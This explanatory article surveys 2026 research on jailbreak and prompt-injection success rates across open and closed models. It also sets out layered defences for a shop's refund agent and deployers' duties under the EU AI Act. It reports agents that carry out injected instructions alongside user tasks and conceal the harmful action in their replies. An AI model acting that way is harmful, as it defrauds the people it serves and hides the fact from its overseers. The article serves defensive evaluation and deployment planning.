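A model that refuses 50 plainly harmful requests may still comply when someone rewords them to get past its training. Small models are easier to mislead than large ones in most direct comparisons, but size is a poor guide to how any one model will behave. No model resists attacks well enough to be safely given unlimited permissions. An organisation that runs its own model also takes on protective work that a closed provider would otherwise do.

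A jailbreak is a user's prompt written to make a model comply with a request that its developer trained it to refuse. Prompt injection plants instructions in material an agent reads, and usually comes from a third party. Researchers measure both by the attack success rate, the share of attempts that make the model do what the attacker wanted. Injection matters to more businesses than jailbreaks, which matter mainly where strangers can type to the model. For example, the wholesaler's invoice agent has no hostile users, but anyone could send it an invoice containing planted instructions.

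### Jailbreaks and model size

In *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, Pal (2026) sent 400 harmful requests to each of twelve models, first in plain form and then inside published jailbreak prompts. The table shows eight of them. A confused reply neither clearly refuses nor clearly complies.

| Model | Where it ran | Plain requests that succeeded | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Confused replies to jailbreaks |
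|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | Locally, 4-bit | 11.8% | 70.8% | 31.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Locally, 4-bit | 8.8% | 51.2% | 12.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Hosted | 1.8% | 12.6% | 1.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Locally, 4-bit | 10.6% | 53.8% | 17.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Hosted | 3.4% | 17.4% | 2.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8B) | Locally, 4-bit | 4.8% | 25.4% | 9.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B (47B) | Hosted | 6.0% | 41.0% | 5.8% |
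| Gemini 2.5 Pro (closed) | Hosted | 1.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |

The jailbreak prompts multiplied the odds of a harmful answer by 6 to 18, and the factor was only slightly higher for small models. With plain requests, Qwen2.5 7B had odds of about 1 to 10, and an elevenfold rise made them roughly even. The 72-billion-parameter version started at about 1 to 55, and an eightfold rise brought its odds to 1 to 7. Small models therefore did worse mostly because they were already more likely to give harmful answers to plain requests. A test with plain requests ranks the models in nearly the right order, but it makes all of them look safer than they are.

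The models differed in more than size. The small ones ran at 4 bits on a free cloud GPU, while the large ones ran on commercial services that may add their own filters. Sampling settings also differed, and Pal did not run any model under both setups to separate these effects. All the models are old by late 2026, so the rates don't describe current ones such as Qwen3.8-27B.

The scoring is also least reliable for the weakest models. A language model judged the replies, and a person rechecked a tenth of them. The two agreed less often on models with high attack success rates. Pal therefore recalculated the results as if the judge had wrongly counted every confused reply as a success. The rates for Qwen2.5 fell to 39.7%, 38.9% and 11.2%. The gap between small and large models remains, but the gap between the two small ones almost disappears.

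Phi-3.5-mini is the clearest exception to the pattern, with less than half the rate of Llama 3.2 3B. It was the only local model that always picked the most probable token, which may have lowered its rate. Pal calls its lead the least stable of the results, but even after the correction for confused replies, its rate was 16.2%, less than half that of any other small model tested.

Earlier studies that Pal cites disagree about whether a model's size affects its resistance to attack. HarmBench, which tested model families from 7 to 70 billion parameters, found no link between size and resistance within a family. In a study of models derived from DeepSeek, the success rate of one automated attack rose from 33% at 1.5 billion parameters to 55% at 32 billion. A buyer therefore can't infer resistance from the parameter count and has to test the model.

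Test results also depend on the subject of the requests. Jailbreaks made Qwen2.5 7B comply with 76% of requests about fraud but only 25% of those about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Each figure could be off by up to 11 points, far less than the difference between them. A shop that tested only the most alarming subjects would overlook fraud, the subject it is most likely to encounter.

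### Injections in documents and web pages

*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (Watson, Bücheler and Richards, 2026) reports the widest gap between small and large models. The researchers had five models produce business documents, such as inspection reports, summaries of suppliers' quotes and customs forms. Across 3,000 trials with injected instructions, the attacks succeeded 89.7% of the time on Qwen2.5 7B, 85.5% on Llama 3.1 8B and 83.8% on Mistral 7B. The rate was 55.8% for GPT-4o and 10.7% for Claude Sonnet 5, although the study's list of models has Sonnet 4.6 instead.

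Claude almost never followed injected instructions to abandon its task, but it followed 45% of those to replace a true fact with a false one, while GPT-4o followed all of them. Watson and colleagues think such false-fact instructions succeed because they look like ordinary corrections.

Some of the attackers' instructions may have been indistinguishable from corrections. Half of the trials placed the instruction at the end of the prompt, where a user's own request might appear. Across all models, these attacks succeeded 73.2% of the time, compared with 57.0% for instructions inside a source document. The 57.0% figure is closer to what a business faces from a dishonest supplier.

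Noticing a prompt injection also doesn't guarantee a safe result. In one trial, Claude noticed an instruction to change a quoted price to one cent, used the real total of $11,040 and reported the attempt. In another, it warned that a document contained a confidential reference number but repeated the number in the warning.

Injections found on real websites succeed much less often. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two databases of internet-connected servers, and confirmed 15,387 injections. Many were defensive, such as those meant to stop AI systems from reusing a site's content. The researchers then had 13 models summarise 100 affected pages in four formats. Small models followed the injected instruction in 4.2% of runs, large open models in 1.2%, and medium-sized and closed models in 0.6%.

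The format of the page made a large difference. When software converted the page to plain text, small models followed 8.0% of injections, and the other groups followed between 2.4% and 3.4%. Plain text removes the signs that a passage was invisible to human visitors. The full page code keeps those signs, but it is longer and exceeded some models' context windows, especially those of small models. A deployer whose hardware has little memory therefore has a reason to choose plain text, even though it is riskier.

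Small models also warned about the injections in only 4.8% of runs, compared with 25.1% for closed models, so the owner of a small model is less likely to learn of an attempted attack.

### When a weak model looks safe

The advantage of large models nearly disappears in a test where the agent has to carry out the attacker's instruction. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models as terminal agents and recorded 26,220 attacked runs without defences. A language model judged whether the injected text had influenced the agent's actions, and a program separately checked for concrete traces, such as a changed password or a stolen file. The table shows ten of the models.

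| Model | Attacks that succeeded, per the judge | Attacks that left traces | Ordinary tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 29.9% | 16.2% | 17.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.0% | 13.9% | 45.0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 10.4% | 6.9% | 65.0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 25.7% | 18.4% | 67.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 13.8% | 9.8% | 72.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano (closed) | 8.4% | 5.6% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5 (closed) | 26.3% | 25.8% | 92.5% |
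| GPT-5.4 (closed) | 12.6% | 19.6% | 92.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (closed) | 3.2% | 11.4% | 62.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (closed) | 41.9% | 36.2% | 92.5% |

The judge scored an average of 20.2% of attacks as successful on the seven open-weight models, all of them small, and 19.2% on the twelve closed models. GPT-5 was about three times as vulnerable as the smaller GPT-5 Nano. It often carried out injected instructions alongside the user's task, as if the task required them. Because GPT-5 still completed 94.3% of users' tasks under attack, most users would have seen a finished task and no sign of the attack.

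These results are compatible with those from business documents. Any of the models can write a false figure into a form, but an attack in a terminal may take several correct commands. Roughly,

attack success = chance of reading the injected text × chance of obeying it × chance of carrying it out

Suppose a capable agent reads the attacker's text in 95% of runs, tries to obey it 20% of the time, and succeeds in carrying it out 95% of the time it tries. The attack then succeeds in 18% of runs. If a weak agent reads the text in 40% of runs, tries to obey it 60% of the time, and succeeds in half of those attempts, the attack succeeds in 12% of runs. The weak agent looks safer, although it is three times as likely to try to obey the text once it has read it.

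Llama 3.2 3B, which completed only 17.5% of its ordinary tasks, may be an example. According to the judge, attacks influenced it more than twice as often as they influenced GPT-5.4, but they left traces slightly less often. Attacks also tended to succeed more often on models that took more steps in ordinary tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the lowest rate in the judge's column because a spending limit cut its runs short, and Nguyen and colleagues warn against treating this low rate as evidence of resistance.

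Chat models can similarly look safe when they fail to reply. Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues (2026) tested ten open models of 1 to 7 billion parameters in *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* and found that some gave no reply to certain attacks. They counted silence as resistance but recorded it as a separate kind of failure, since a customer with a real question might also get no answer.

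An operator comparing models should measure ordinary task completion as well as the attack success rate, and separately count the runs in which the agent read the injected text. If attacks fail only because a small model can't carry them out, that safety may not last. Extra training or a better harness that helps the model finish its own tasks could also help it finish an attacker's.

### How much the developer's training matters

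*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to mislead agents built on 13 models. Of these attempts, 8,648 succeeded, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most scenarios, an attempt counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply to the user concealed it. Scores on a science test predicted resistance only weakly. The model's family, and probably how its developer trained it, mattered more.

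The contest included no small open-weight models, but its results show that size alone doesn't protect an open model. When the researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model, 53% worked on Qwen3 VL, which has 235 billion parameters, and 2.5% worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Part of the weakness of small open models may therefore come from less safety training rather than their size.

Even a 0.5% success rate is too high for an agent with wide permissions. At that rate, an attacker who makes 200 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent. Contestants knew more about their targets than most real attackers would, which probably raised their success rates, but real attackers can keep trying for longer than three weeks. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that deployers need limits outside the model as well as better training.

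### What the provider no longer does

In *SAFESHIELD*, Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary (2026) describe local deployment of small models as shifting safety duties from the provider to the deployer. The table shows a typical division of these duties.

| Task | Closed provider | Organisation that runs its own model |
|---|---|---|
| Watching for attacks | Monitors requests from all its customers | Sees only its own requests, and only if it logs them |
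| Stopping abusers | Suspends or removes accounts | Has to identify and block its own users |
| Repairing weaknesses | Updates the model or its filters for everyone | Has to find, test and install a replacement |
| Screening prompts and replies | Can run filters around the model | Has to choose and run filters |
| Limiting the agent's actions | Leaves most of this to the customer | Sets the limits itself |

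A model provider can do little to stop prompt injection by banning accounts, because an attacker can hide instructions in a supplier's invoice without an account. The provider also can't easily ban one abusive shopper from a shop's chatbot, since all the requests arrive through the shop's account. The shop has to ban abusive shoppers itself, whichever model it uses.

Losing central updates is more serious. A self-hosted model stays the same until its owner replaces it, which makes it predictable but also preserves its weaknesses. Jaiswal and colleagues point out that nobody can quickly patch downloaded copies, and that an attacker can practise on the same model offline indefinitely. Fine-tuning may also have weakened the model's refusals, in which case the developer's published safety results no longer apply.

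Deployers can build some of the missing protection from free parts, but they have to connect the parts properly. SafeShield, a question-answering system for small models, decides whether to accept each request, how to handle it, whether it has enough evidence to answer, and whether to release the answer. It records the reason for each decision. In one test, Zhou and colleagues left every check running but withheld the evidence found by an earlier step from the final one. The accuracy of the system's release decisions fell from 96.0% to 69.5%. SafeShield handles single questions, so the result doesn't show how well the same design would protect an agent that uses tools.

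A simple first step is to tell the model in its system prompt to disregard commands found in files and tool results. Nguyen and colleagues tested this and other defences on five models. In their tests, 58.2% of attack attempts succeeded without protection. The warning cut this to 14.3%, and labels showing where each piece of text came from cut it to about 26%. With the warning, GPT-4o-mini completed more of its ordinary work, but Gemma 3 12B completed 16.9 percentage points less. Since one attack in seven still succeeded, deployers need other protections as well.

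### Limits around a refund agent

Someone may try to get the shop's refund agent to pay out money that isn't due, but no text the model reads can change the limits the shop sets in ordinary software.

The shop first gives the agent narrow permissions. It can read the logged-in customer's orders and request a refund, but it can't open other customers' records, change prices or send email. If an injected instruction causes the agent to request the customer list, the database rejects the request. Permissions can't prevent misuse of the refund function, which the agent needs for its job.

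Code then checks the details of each refund. The order must belong to that customer and have no earlier refund, the amount can't exceed the price paid, and the money can go only to the original card. A request for 900 euros on a 30-euro order fails, however convincing the message that led to it. But code can't tell whether a vase arrived broken, so a false damage claim on a genuine order passes these checks.

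Spending caps limit the cost of such lies. The shop might allow 50 euros per refund without approval and 1,000 euros a day across all customers. The most it can lose through automatic refunds is then

daily cap × days until someone notices

or 3,000 euros over a three-day weekend. Without the daily cap, a group with 200 accounts and a genuine order on each could take 10,000 euros in an afternoon. Caps don't catch any single theft below the limit. An attacker who uses up the daily allowance also blocks refunds for honest customers until the next day.

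Larger refunds need approval from an employee, who should see the customer's original message and the order record, because a misled agent may write a summary that hides what happened, as in the contest's successful attacks. A forged photograph may fool the employee too, and people may stop reading carefully after approving a hundred routine cases. If 200 of the shop's 1,000 monthly requests need approval and each takes two minutes, the employee spends nearly seven hours a month on them.

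The harness and the payment system should each keep a log of every refund and the messages behind it. Logs don't stop a payment, so staff need to examine them afterwards to find patterns, such as a sudden rise in claims for one product, and work out which refunds to reverse.

The last limit is a separate filter model that reads incoming messages and flags suspected attacks. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, two filter models designed for chat reduced the attack success rate from 58.2% to about 44%, a drop of only about a quarter. Jaiswal and colleagues found that light filters caught simple attacks but failed on long, elaborate prompts. A filter also can't recognise "my parcel never came" as an attack, because the message contains no instruction and may be true.

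False alarms are another drawback of a filter. If 10 of 10,000 messages are attacks and the filter wrongly flags 2% of the rest, staff receive about 200 false alarms and at most 10 real ones. If the shop sends flagged conversations to an employee without blocking the customer, a false alarm does less harm but still takes staff time.

Together, these limits can matter more than the choice of model. Suppose attackers make 100 attempts a month. If 85 succeed against a small model with a 50-euro cap on each refund, the shop loses at most 4,250 euros. If 10 succeed against a closed model that can refund a 900-euro laptop each time, the shop could lose 9,000 euros. Applying the same limits to the closed model would reduce that loss to at most 500 euros, so the model's resistance to attack still matters.

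Payment caps and limits on database permissions protect much less when the harm comes from the text a model produces. An offline medical assistant that only gives advice makes no payments and has no database permissions. Its safety depends more on the model, the guidelines it draws on and the health worker who reads the answer.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, an organisation's duties depend mainly on its role and on what it uses an AI system for. The definition quoted by the law firm Taylor Wessing describes a deployer as a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal purposes. A shop is therefore a deployer whether it runs Qwen on its own server or pays for a closed service.

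*Article 26* on artificialintelligenceact.eu defines a provider as one that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A shop that builds an agent around a downloaded model and offers it to customers under the shop's name is probably both provider and deployer.

According to the law firm Cobalt, amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the strictest rules but left others in place. The table combines Cobalt's account with dates from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026.

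| Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid prohibited uses of AI | Providers and deployers | 2 February 2025, with additions on 2 December 2026 |
| Support staff in learning about AI | Providers and deployers | 2 February 2025, eased in July 2026 |
| Tell people they are dealing with an AI system | Providers | 2 August 2026 |
| Disclose deepfakes | Deployers | 2 August 2026 |
| Meet the rules for high-risk uses listed in the Act | Providers and deployers | 2 December 2027 |
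| Meet the rules for high-risk AI in regulated products | Providers and deployers | 2 August 2028 |

Organisations must still help their staff understand AI, but since July they no longer have to guarantee that each person reaches a certain level, according to AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026).

A refund agent is unlikely to count as high-risk. An agent that decides whom to offer a shift, like the one for home-care agencies, might count if it operated in the EU, because the Act's list covers some employment decisions. From December 2027, the deployer of a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, maintain the quality of the data it uses and monitor how it works. According to Steptoe's *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024), the deployer must inform those concerned and suspend use if a risk appears. Under the European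 Commission's text of *Article 26*, employers must also tell affected workers and their representatives before using the system. The compliance company Klarvo also lists a duty to keep the system's logs for at least six months.

According to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, a deployer becomes a provider if it rebrands or substantially modifies someone else's system, or repurposes it for a high-risk use. The legal test doesn't depend on whether anyone changed the weights. A recruitment firm that adapted a general chatbot to rank job applicants could become a provider even if it changed only the prompt. Fine-tuning a model to write friendlier replies for a shop would not create a high-risk use.

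According to Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, providers of high-risk systems must put them through a formal assessment before use, sign a declaration of conformity, register them and correct any faults. A small firm that turns an open model into such a system can't leave these duties to the model's developer.

The amended text of the Act published by Osborne Clarke (2026) exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they are high-risk, fall under the prohibitions or are subject to the transparency rules. An agent that talks to customers is therefore subject to the Act even if every part of it is open-source.

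National authorities will supervise most organisations that build on another company's model. For example, a French shop that built its refund agent on Qwen would answer to a French authority. The amending law, published on EUR-Lex, gives the EU's AI Office sole responsibility for most systems whose provider and model developer belong to the same corporate group.
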